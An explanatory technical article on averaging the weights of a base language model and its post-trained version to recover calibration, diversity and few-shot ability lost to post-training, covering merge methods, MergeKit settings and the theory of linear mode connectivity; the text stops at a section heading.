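# Interpolating weights between base and fine-tuned language models to trade alignment against retained properties

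## What post-training changes and what it means to average two models

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train the network in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet, and becomes a base model. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, give helpful answers and decline some harmful requests. The resulting post-trained model is the kind most people use in chatbots. Post-training also removes some of the base model's properties. Weight interpolation can partly restore them with little computation, by averaging each weight in the base model with the corresponding weight in the post-trained model to make a new model.

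### From base model to post-trained model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

This procedure doesn't take into account what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes an example. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, replied with three more story assignments. This is a reasonable guess about how a web page containing that request might continue,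 but it is useless as an answer. Users of base models often get around the problem by putting a few worked examples of the task in the prompt. A model's ability to pick up a task this way is called its few-shot ability.

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into an assistant in steps that later developers have mostly kept in some form. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the model on good answers that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Like pretraining, SFT teaches the model to predict the next token, but on different text.

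Then came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. The language model then generated answers of its own, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to maximise

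E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) and π_SFT(y|x) are the probabilities that the current model and the SFT model, respectively, give to that answer. The second term penalizes moving away from the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model that moves too far can produce bad answers that score well.

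A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Some developers also add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A "post-trained model" is a model produced by any of these recipes.

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, so the two models shared nearly all of their training.

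### Why keep anything of the base model

The contractors preferred the fine-tuned model by a wide margin, and most users don't want the base model back. But some uses depend on properties of the base model that the contractors were not rating.

Suppose a system uses a language model to answer factual questions and sends any answer the model gives a probability below 95% to a person. This works if the model gives its wrong answers low probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) found that base models mostly do this, but their post-trained versions made near-certain errors, which would pass the filter, 10 to 35 times as often.

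Other uses need varied outputs. Someone who uses a model to estimate how a population would answer a survey wants the whole distribution of answers, including the unpopular ones, and someone who asks for twenty story ideas wants them to differ. Variety also helps detect doubtful answers. A common way to do this is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) points out that this test is uninformative when the model gives the same answer every time, whether right or wrong.

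Post-training can weaken a model's broad knowledge and few-shot ability. The base model was trained on a huge range of text, and post-training covers only a narrow slice of that range, so skills outside the slice, such as translation or reading comprehension, can decay. A developer whose system relies on examples in the prompt may find that the assistant responds to them less well than the base model did.

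### The alignment tax

These losses are usually called the alignment tax, meaning what a model loses in other abilities or properties when its developer post-trains it. The term predates the practice, and Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the most competent AI one could have instead.

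Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured this in language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their main intervention was very light, just a prompt placed before the user's text. It contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models clearly worse but slightly improved models of 13 and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, a language test, it slightly lowered scores at every size. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

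Ouyang and colleagues found that their RLHF models scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. They worried that a customer who cares about those tasks would have a reason to choose the less aligned model. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning reduced the drops in score on every dataset and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the model still trailed on the others. Increasing the penalty β worked less well, because it cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD or DROP scores.

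The term "alignment tax" also has meanings that have little to do with model weights. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, the money and labour that alignment takes, and the delay before release. It suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing the aligned model needs to match its score from before alignment. If the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Of the three taxes, averaging weights can reduce only lost performance, broadly understood.

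A tax figure can mislead because it is a net figure, with gains subtracted from losses. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights, on 121,305 items that test whether a model prefers a grammatical form to an ungrammatical one. Post-training turned 14.5% of the items from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right, for a reported tax of 11.6 percentage points. The base model had only weakly preferred the right form on most of the lost items, so a small change was enough to flip them, and "forgetting" may be too strong a word for some of these losses.

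For several years, researchers mostly measured the alignment tax as lost accuracy. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treated it as the forgetting of pretrained abilities, and found that translation and reading comprehension kept falling as the reward rose. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argued that this view was too narrow, because post-training also damages calibration and makes outputs less diverse, sometimes in models whose accuracy hardly changes. Liu uses the term specifically for the loss of diversity. Askell and colleagues had listed calibration as part of honesty, one of their three requirements for an aligned assistant, so by their definition a model that loses calibration also becomes less aligned in that respect.

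### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if the probability it gives an answer matches how often such answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it as a condition that should hold for every confidence p between 0 and 1:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite test, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Ten bins is a common choice: 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

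ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of answers in bin m, |B_m| is the number of answers in that bin, n is the total number of answers, acc is the bin's accuracy, and conf is its average confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 45 are right, a gap of 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. It gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 57 are right, a gap of 0.03. Each group is half of the test, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.24, where 0 is a perfect score.

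A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On questions with four options, a model that always picks at random with 25% confidence will be right about a quarter of the time, so its ECE will be near 0. ECE also depends on the definition of confidence. On a multiple-choice test, confidence is normally the probability of the chosen option. For written answers, Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which stops long answers from getting low confidence merely because they are long. ECE values from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

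One reason to expect good calibration from a base model is its pretraining loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. Guo and colleagues note that the expected value of this loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the real ones. Statisticians call a loss with this property "proper". SFT also uses a proper loss, but RLHF and DPO do not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore predicts that post-training can break calibration. In the one model family that it followed through the stages, the DPO model was the badly calibrated one.

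### Mode collapse and the Pareto front

The same change of objective can narrow a model's outputs. This narrowing is called mode collapse when the outputs concentrate on a few answers even though many would be valid, as when ten requests for a poem return nearly the same poem. Giving the same answer to an arithmetic problem every time is not a fault, because only one answer is correct.

The RLHF objective above shows how this can happen. Suppose the SFT model assigns equal probability to two answers, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. Without the penalty, always giving that answer maximizes reward. With the penalty, the optimal model multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. If β is 0.25, the odds between the two answers go from even to about 55 to 1. A mild preference among raters has become a near certainty in the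 model, whereas next-token training on text in which people split evenly would have produced even odds. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the severity of the collapse varies considerably between model families and recipes.

Anyone who wants both helpfulness and the base model's properties therefore has to compare models on two or more measures. The standard tool is the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Suppose four models score 80, 76, 70 and 60 on following instructions, with ECEs of 0.40, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. The third has a lower score and a higher ECE than the second, so there is no reason to pick it. The other three form the front, and the choice among them depends on what the model is for.

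### Averaging the weights

A base model and its post-trained version normally have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. That makes it possible to average them:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_post

θ_base and θ_post stand for the full lists of weights, and λ is the mixing ratio, the share of the post-trained model. At λ = 0 the formula gives back the base model and at λ = 1 the post-trained one. If some weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the post-trained model, then at λ = 0.7 it becomes 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.27. Another way to write the formula is θ_base + λ(θ_post − θ_base), which reads as "start from the base model and apply only part of the change that post-training made". The earlier checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, need not be the base model itself. Lin and colleagues averaged the models from just before and just after RLHF,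 both of which had already been through SFT.

Averaging produces a single model that has as many weights as either parent and takes the same memory and time to run, unlike an ensemble, which runs both models on every prompt and combines their outputs. Averaging also needs no further training. Ouyang and colleagues had to build their remedy into the reinforcement learning itself, but anyone who can download the two models can average them afterwards, and Hu and colleagues note that this does not require a GPU. The method does require both sets of weights, so people outside the developer cannot use it when a company offers its model only through an online service, or releases the post-trained version but not the base model.

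Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a very bad one, because a network's output does not change linearly with its weights. Averaging a base model with its fine-tuned version seems to work because the two lie close together in a region where the models in between also perform well.

Even then, averaging could be a poor tradeoff. If every property changed linearly with λ, a model at λ = 0.5 would regain half of the lost calibration and lose half of the gained helpfulness. The method is attractive only to the extent that the changes are nonlinear, so that some property of the base model returns quickly while the ability to follow instructions and the refusals added by safety training last longer. Anyone who makes or judges such a model needs to know how much of each property returns at a given λ and how much helpfulness is lost.

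## Choosing the two checkpoints and computing the average

The formula θ(λ) works for any two checkpoints with the same architecture, so the first step is to choose which two to average. Researchers have mostly averaged a base model with its final post-trained version, the model just before RLHF with the one just after, or an early checkpoint with a late one from the same SFT run. The choice matters because averaging can only undo training that took place between the two checkpoints.

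### Which pair to average

Pairing the base model with the final post-trained model spans all of post-training, so the average can partly reverse a loss whether SFT, RLHF or DPO caused it. It also partly reverses changes the developer wanted. Hu and colleagues used this pair with Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, used it with 18 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. The pair is popular partly because developers often release both models. They rarely release the checkpoints in between, and İrsoy and colleagues used averages as a substitute for them.

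Lin and colleagues used the narrower pair from before and after RLHF, starting from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned on conversations from a dataset called ShareGPT. To see how this differs from the wider pair, call the base model B, the SFT model S and the final model R. The two averages are then:

Base and final: θ(λ) = B + λ(S − B) + λ(R − S)

SFT and final: θ(λ) = B + (S − B) + λ(R − S)

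In the second line, the whole SFT change, S − B, stays in the model at every λ. If SFT has already damaged calibration or few-shot ability, no choice of λ can undo the damage by moving the weights back towards the base model. Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax relative to the SFT model, so their figures exclude any losses caused by SFT itself. The advantage of this pair is that every model along the path has had full SFT and can answer requests.

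Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaged checkpoints from the same SFT run. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on mathematics problems for ten epochs and averaged later checkpoints with the one from the end of the first epoch, to keep the early checkpoint's varied solutions along with the later one's accuracy. This can undo some of the changes made in later epochs, but none of those made in the first.

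In another experiment, Dang and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained, and trained it for five more epochs on worked solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems. They used epoch 3 as the early checkpoint because pass@k for large k began to improve more slowly around then. Neither checkpoint is close to the base model, so averaging them can't restore what the original post-training removed. Outsiders also seldom have early SFT checkpoints, so mainly those who run the training can use them.

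A mixing ratio that works for one kind of checkpoint pair is weak evidence of what will work for another. At λ = 0.5, averaging the base and final models keeps half of the total weight change from post-training, while averaging the SFT and final models keeps all of the change from SFT and half of the change from RLHF.

The later checkpoint should also descend from the earlier one. Two models can share a family name and an architecture without one descending from the other, for example when a developer retrains the base model and releases a new version. Hu and colleagues suggest that averaging a post-trained model with a newer version of its base might work, but they did not try it.

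### The linear average and its other names

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) gives a few lines of code for linear interpolation, under the name WiSE-FT. The code loads both checkpoints, checks that their tensors (arrays of weights) have the same names, averages each pair using the formula for θ(λ), and loads the results into the model. Trying another λ only requires repeating the averaging and the evaluation.

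The literature also describes this operation as adding a scaled task vector. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, so adding λτ to the pretrained weights gives the linear average. One can also add the task vectors of several models together, or subtract a task vector to weaken a behaviour.

"Partial adaptation" is another name for it, and it comes from work with a different goal. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, wanted to teach a post-trained model new facts from plain text, such as a year of news articles. Training the post-trained model directly on such text can damage its ability to follow instructions. They instead trained the base model on the text, producing a change Ψ, and then added the change Δ that the developer's post-training had made:

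θ = θ_base + αΨ + βΔ, where Δ = θ_post − θ_base

Fleshman and Van Durme got good results across models and datasets with α and β both set to 0.5, and they called this scaling down "partial adaptation." If there is no new text to learn, the Ψ term disappears and β is the same as λ. İrsoy and colleagues adopted the name for this simpler case. *RE-AdaptIR* (2024) connects the two names by describing Δ as a multi-task version of a task vector.

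### Spherical interpolation

Hu and colleagues used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) for their main results. It treats each set of weights as an arrow from the origin and moves along the arc between the two arrows, where linear interpolation cuts straight across. The first step is to find the angle Ω between them from their dot product and lengths:

cos Ω = (θ_0 · θ_1) / (‖θ_0‖ ‖θ_1‖)

Here θ_0 is the earlier checkpoint and θ_1 the later one. The angle then sets the two coefficients:

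θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_0 + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] θ_1

If two weight vectors have the same length and are 10 degrees apart, their difference is about 17% as long as either one. At λ = 0.5, SLERP multiplies each vector by sin 5° / sin 10°, or about 0.502, while the linear average multiplies each by 0.500. The linear average is about 0.4% shorter than the original vectors because the straight line between them passes slightly closer to the origin than the arc does, whereas SLERP preserves their length. At λ = 0.7, the SLERP coefficients are about 0.301 and 0.702, compared with 0.300 and 0.700 for the linear average. The two methods give substantially different results only when the angle is large. At 90 degrees, SLERP's midpoint coefficients are about 0.707, and its result is about 41% longer than the linear average.

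When the angle is close to zero, the formula divides one tiny number by another. A program should then switch to the linear average, which gives nearly the same result.

### DARE-TIES

DARE-TIES combines two methods for merging several fine-tuned models. One of them, *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), is designed to stop the models' changes from cancelling each other. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 20% by default) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the changes across models and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, multiplies the result by a scaling factor, and adds it to the base model.

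For example, if three models change a weight by +0.003, +0.001 and −0.002, the total is positive, so TIES averages only the two positive changes and gets +0.002. A plain average of all three would be about +0.0007.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduces DARE, which removes changes at random instead of by size. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the surviving changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.002 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.02 otherwise, so its average is still 0.002. DARE-TIES replaces the trimming step with this random drop and keeps the vote on signs.

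A model can still work after this because each output of a layer is a sum over very many weights, so the random errors tend to cancel. Yu and colleagues proved that a linear layer's expected output stays the same, and found that they could remove 90% or even 99% of the changes in SFT models with little effect on performance. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extends the argument from a layer's output to the model's loss, which stays about the same when the number of weights is very large.

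With one base model and one post-trained model, there is no second set of changes to disagree with, so the vote on signs does nothing. The method reduces to:

θ(λ) = θ_base + λ · (1 − m) ⊙ (θ_post − θ_base) / (1 − p)

In this formula, m is a random list of zeros and ones, with a share p of ones, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Averaged over random draws of m, the result is exactly the linear average. Any single draw adds noise, and this kind of pair lacks the conflict between models that DARE-TIES was built to handle, so there is little reason to prefer it here except to check whether a result depends on the method.

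### Whether the choice of method matters

Hu and colleagues used it as such a check and found that all three methods produced similar curves. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at λ = 0.5, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions with ten options, was 44.1% with SLERP, 44.0% with linear interpolation and 43.3% with DARE-TIES. The ECEs were 0.265, 0.266 and 0.282, compared with 0.533 for the post-trained model. They did not tune the DARE-TIES drop rate, so its slightly worse results may not be inherent to the method.

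There are exceptions on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a minimum length. For Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 0.6, the SLERP model scored 53.4% and the linear model 32.7%, although the two were level at λ = 0.9 and nearly level at 0.5. The weights probably didn't cause this gap, because with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 at λ = 0.5, the SLERP and linear models had identical accuracy and ECE on three other benchmarks, to every reported digit, but scored 24.8% and 20.0% on IFEval. A difference in how the test formatted prompts or generated answers would explain this better. SLERP and DARE-TIES also differ on IFEval for Llama 3.1 8B. SLERP rises from 14.4% at λ = 0.1 to 39.2% at 0.9, while DARE-TIES goes only from 28.8% to 35.6%.

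*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods on a different kind of pair: Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model and Meditron, a version of the same base model with extensive further pretraining on medical text. Linear interpolation and SLERP scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks. DARE-TIES did worse, with 41.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU against 48.4% for linear interpolation. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 36.4%, below Meditron's 38.4%, which contradicts the paper's statement that every merged model beat Meditron on the medical tests.

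A result from Yu and colleagues may explain the failure. They found that SFT usually changes weights by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining can quickly change them by around 0.03, and DARE stops working on changes that large. For a base model and a post-trained version of it, the linear average is the sensible default, and SLERP is equally good.

### Running the merge with MergeKit

Goddard and colleagues present MergeKit, an open-source program that performs all of these merges. The user writes a short configuration file naming the models, the method and its settings, which others can use to repeat the merge easily. The program loads only the tensors it needs for each operation, so it can run on a laptop with limited memory. Settings can apply to the whole model or to parts of it.

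A configuration for a linear average at λ = 0.7 could look like this:

```
merge_method: linear
models:
  - model: path/to/base
    parameters:
      weight: 0.3
  - model: path/to/post-trained
    parameters:
      weight: 0.7
dtype: float32
tokenizer:
  source: path/to/post-trained
```

The last three lines deal with numerical precision and with the vocabulary, where a merge can go wrong without producing an error message.

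### Tokens, templates and precision

A model stores one row of weights, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Post-training sometimes adds tokens, typically to mark where a user's turn begins and ends, and the base model has no matching rows to average. Among the 18 models that İrsoy and colleagues tested, this happened only with Mixtral 8x22B. They used λ = 1 for the weights that existed only in the post-trained model, which copies them unchanged.

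The documentation for Arcee's *mergekit* describes a rule with the same effect. If only one model has a token, the program copies that token's embedding row into the other model, so averaging leaves the row unchanged. The configuration needs to name a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The older default in *mergekit* copied the base model's tokenizer and cut both embedding tables to the smaller size, which would discard the new markers.

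The problem is harder to notice when the base model's vocabulary already reserves rows for such markers but pretraining never used them. The tables match in size, but the merge mixes trained rows with essentially meaningless ones. MergeKit can make a chosen token keep the post-trained model's row.

Some models, including Google's Gemma, have "tied" weights, meaning they use a single embedding table both to embed input tokens and to score the next token. A merge should process a tied table once and use the result in both places. If a checkpoint file contains two copies and the program merges them separately, linear interpolation still gives two identical tables, but DARE-TIES draws different random numbers for each, so the copies no longer match. If only one of the two checkpoint files contains the second copy, the check on tensor names from WiSE-FT will detect the mismatch.

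The chat template, which wraps a user's message in the markers the model was trained with, is text stored alongside the weights, so averaging the weights does not produce one. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, used the post-trained model's template for every model they compared, including their averages. This is the natural choice for a model meant to work as an assistant. Many base models have no template, and İrsoy and colleagues skipped their instruction-following test for those models. If the template changes partway through a series of λ values, the scores will reflect the change of format as well as the change of weights.

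Numerical precision matters because the differences between the checkpoints are small. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which neighbouring values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart. If post-training moved a weight by one step, BF16 has no value in between, so the average will round to either the base weight or the post-trained one. It is best to compute the average in 32-bit precision, as the configuration above does, and round once at the end if the finished model must be in BF16. This rounding seems to do little harm, since Hu and colleagues ran all their merged models in BF16 and still got mostly smooth curves.

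### Converting other papers' symbols

Papers differ in which checkpoint the mixing ratio refers to, so copying a value without checking can put most of the weight on the wrong checkpoint. Dang and colleagues, for example, use the name WiSE-FT, but their ratio runs in the opposite direction from the one in the original WiSE-FT paper.

| Source | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Formula in the source | Conversion |
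|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (WiSE-FT) | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ | λ = α |
| Lin and colleagues | SFT | After RLHF | (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ | λ = α |
| İrsoy and colleagues | Base | Post-trained | W_B + λ(W_I − W_B) | λ unchanged |
| Dang and colleagues | Early SFT | Late SFT | δw₀ + (1 − δ)w_t | λ = 1 − δ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Base | Post-trained | αM_pre + (1 − α)M_post | λ = 1 − α |

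Zhang and colleagues report α = 0.85 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma. In their formula, α is the base model's share, so the Llama and Gemma averages would be 85% and 90% base model (λ = 0.15 and 0.10). Qwen would then have the largest post-trained share of the three, yet its average lost the most quality on poems and stories. The results make more sense if the reported α is the post-trained model's share, although the three families could also respond differently to averaging. It would be safer to try both readings when reusing these ratios.

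## Why averaging the weights of related models works

Averaging the weights of two good networks from separate training runs usually fails because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. If the first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs, it computes |x|. Swapping the two units gives a second network that also computes |x|. But when the two networks' weights are averaged, each unit multiplies x by (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the output is always zero.

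A large network's neurons can be reordered in an enormous number of ways without changing its output, so two separate training runs are unlikely to arrive at the same order. A base model and its post-trained version avoid this problem because post-training starts from the base model's finished weights.

### Linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much training two networks must share before their average works. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They then tested 30 evenly spaced averages of the two results and computed the error barrier:

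barrier = max_λ E(θ(λ)) − ½ [E(θ_0) + E(θ_1)]

E is the error rate, and θ_0 and θ_1 are the two finished networks. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that every model on the straight line between them performs about as well as they do. Frankle and colleagues treated barriers of up to two percentage points as zero to allow for noise.

With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights. The error of their averages rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, a classifier of handwritten digits. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared about the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network for the CIFAR-10 image dataset, and about the first 20% for ResNet-50, a larger one for the ImageNet photo collection. Copies that split later also had less time to drift apart, and this could have explained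 the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving the copies of two networks a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers stayed the same.

By this standard, a base model and its post-trained version split very late, as GPT-3 and InstructGPT did. But Frankle and colleagues kept the same data and objective after the split, whereas post-training changes both.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick drawings. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks, and some averages did slightly better than both. Pairs trained on the same task from random weights did have a barrier, even when both networks started from the same random weights. The weights of the fine-tuned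 pairs were also much closer together. On clip art, the distance was 178, compared with 822 for the pair trained from random weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues describe such fine-tuned networks as lying in the same "basin". They define a basin as a convex region, meaning that the line between any two points in it stays inside. The loss must be nearly constant within the region and higher just outside. On one photograph classification task, they found a basin with an average error of 21.1%, and the error at individual points differed from that figure by an average of at most 0.4 percentage points.

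These experiments compare two fine-tuned versions of one model, rather than a base model and its post-trained version. The distances in weight space are similar, since the clip-art networks were 157 from the pretrained network and 178 from each other. But the pretrained network could not do the new task at all, so its score on that task was not meaningful. Testing interpolation between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version required a pretrained model that could already do the task.

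### WiSE-FT

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, the paper that introduced WiSE-FT, addresses a problem with CLIP that resembles the alignment tax. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it better at ImageNet but worse on test sets with the same kinds of objects in unfamiliar forms. To remedy this, WiSE-FT averages CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

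The results for one of the larger CLIP models, with all layers fine-tuned, were as follows (accuracy in %):

| Test set | Images | CLIP (λ = 0) | Average (λ = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | A new test set built like the original | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
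| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | Objects from a separate collection | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network misclassified | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |

The averaged model beat both original models on all six test sets. Its mean accuracy across the five shifted sets was 76.9%, against 73.4% for CLIP and 68.6% for the fine-tuned model. The paper's headline gains of 4 to 6 points on the shifted sets and 1.6 points on ImageNet are relative to prior work. Compared with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, the gain on ImageNet at λ = 0.5 was 0.6 points.

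The paper recommends λ = 0.5, an equal average of the two models, when nothing is known about the task. Choosing the best ratio for each test set separately would have added at most 1.1 points. On six further distribution shifts, such as satellite images from other regions, the average beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on the original kind of data.

Fine-tuning more gently, by changing the learning rate, training length or penalty on distance from CLIP's weights, did no better than the curve of averages. The only other method that matched the curve was keeping a running average of the weights during training. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing these settings. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but their accuracy on the shifted sets differed by as much as 8 points.

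In one case, it is possible to say exactly what the average does. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the last layer, W, and leaves the rest of the network, which turns an image x into a list of features g(x), as it was. The scores for the labels are then g(x)ᵀW, and

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − λ)W_0 + λW_1] = (1 − λ) g(x)ᵀW_0 + λ g(x)ᵀW_1

Here, averaging the weights is the same as running both models and averaging their scores. This helps when each model is more confident on the images it handles better. If CLIP scores the right label 4 points above a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model scores the wrong label 1 point above the right one, the average at λ = 0.5 puts the right label 1.5 points ahead. Consistent with this explanation, CLIP had the larger gap between its top two scores on most shifted sets, and the fine-tuned model had the larger gap on ImageNet.

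When only the last layer was tuned, the averaged model scored 75.9% on the shifted sets, higher than either model alone. On ImageNet it scored 83.7%, below the fine-tuned model's 85.2%. Averaging with all layers tuned gave better results on both measures, but the exact equality doesn't hold in that case, and the paper leaves the shape of the error landscape between the two models as an open problem.

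### How the mixing ratio relates to the RLHF penalty

For RLHF, averaging outputs has a precise meaning. As the first section explained, the model that best balances reward against the penalty β multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β):

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π_ref is the model before RLHF, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now mix the two models geometrically, by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling:

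π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) drops out because it is the same for every answer. This leaves the earlier formula for the best model, with β/λ in place of β. At λ = 0.5, the mix is exactly the model that RLHF would ideally have produced with twice the penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved this result and built a method on it in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*.

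In the earlier example, a reward difference of one point with β = 0.25 turned even odds into odds of about 55 to 1. Mixing at λ = 0.5 raises the effective penalty to 0.5, which lowers the odds to about 7 to 1.

The geometric mix can be computed without knowing the reward. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the post-trained model gives them 95% and 5%. At λ = 0.5, the geometric mix has weights of √(0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 0.755 and √(0.40 × 0.05) ≈ 0.141. Dividing each by their sum gives about 84% and 16%, whereas averaging the probabilities directly would give 77.5% and 22.5%. The geometric mix halves the change in log-odds, but here it keeps more than half of the change in probability.

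A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A geometric mix of two next-token distributions is therefore the same as an average of their logits. Weight interpolation averages at an earlier point, before the network has computed any logits, so it gives the same result only if the logits change linearly as the weights move from one checkpoint to the other. To second order, the difference is:

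h(θ(λ)) ≈ (1 − λ)h_base + λh_post − ½ λ(1 − λ)c

Here h stands for the logits and c for their curvature (second derivative) along the line between the checkpoints. The error is largest at λ = 0.5. It also grows quickly with distance, because doubling the change in every weight roughly quadruples c. This suggests that weight interpolation will track the mix well when post-training has changed the weights only slightly, but it doesn't prove that c is small for any particular model.

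The link to the penalty also assumes that RLHF reached its optimum, which real training does not, and that the earlier checkpoint is the model from just before RLHF. The algebra still works for a base model if r is defined as whatever reward would turn it into the post-trained model. But that "reward" includes everything SFT taught, such as the chat format, and β/λ no longer corresponds to a setting the developer chose.

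### Mixing the outputs directly

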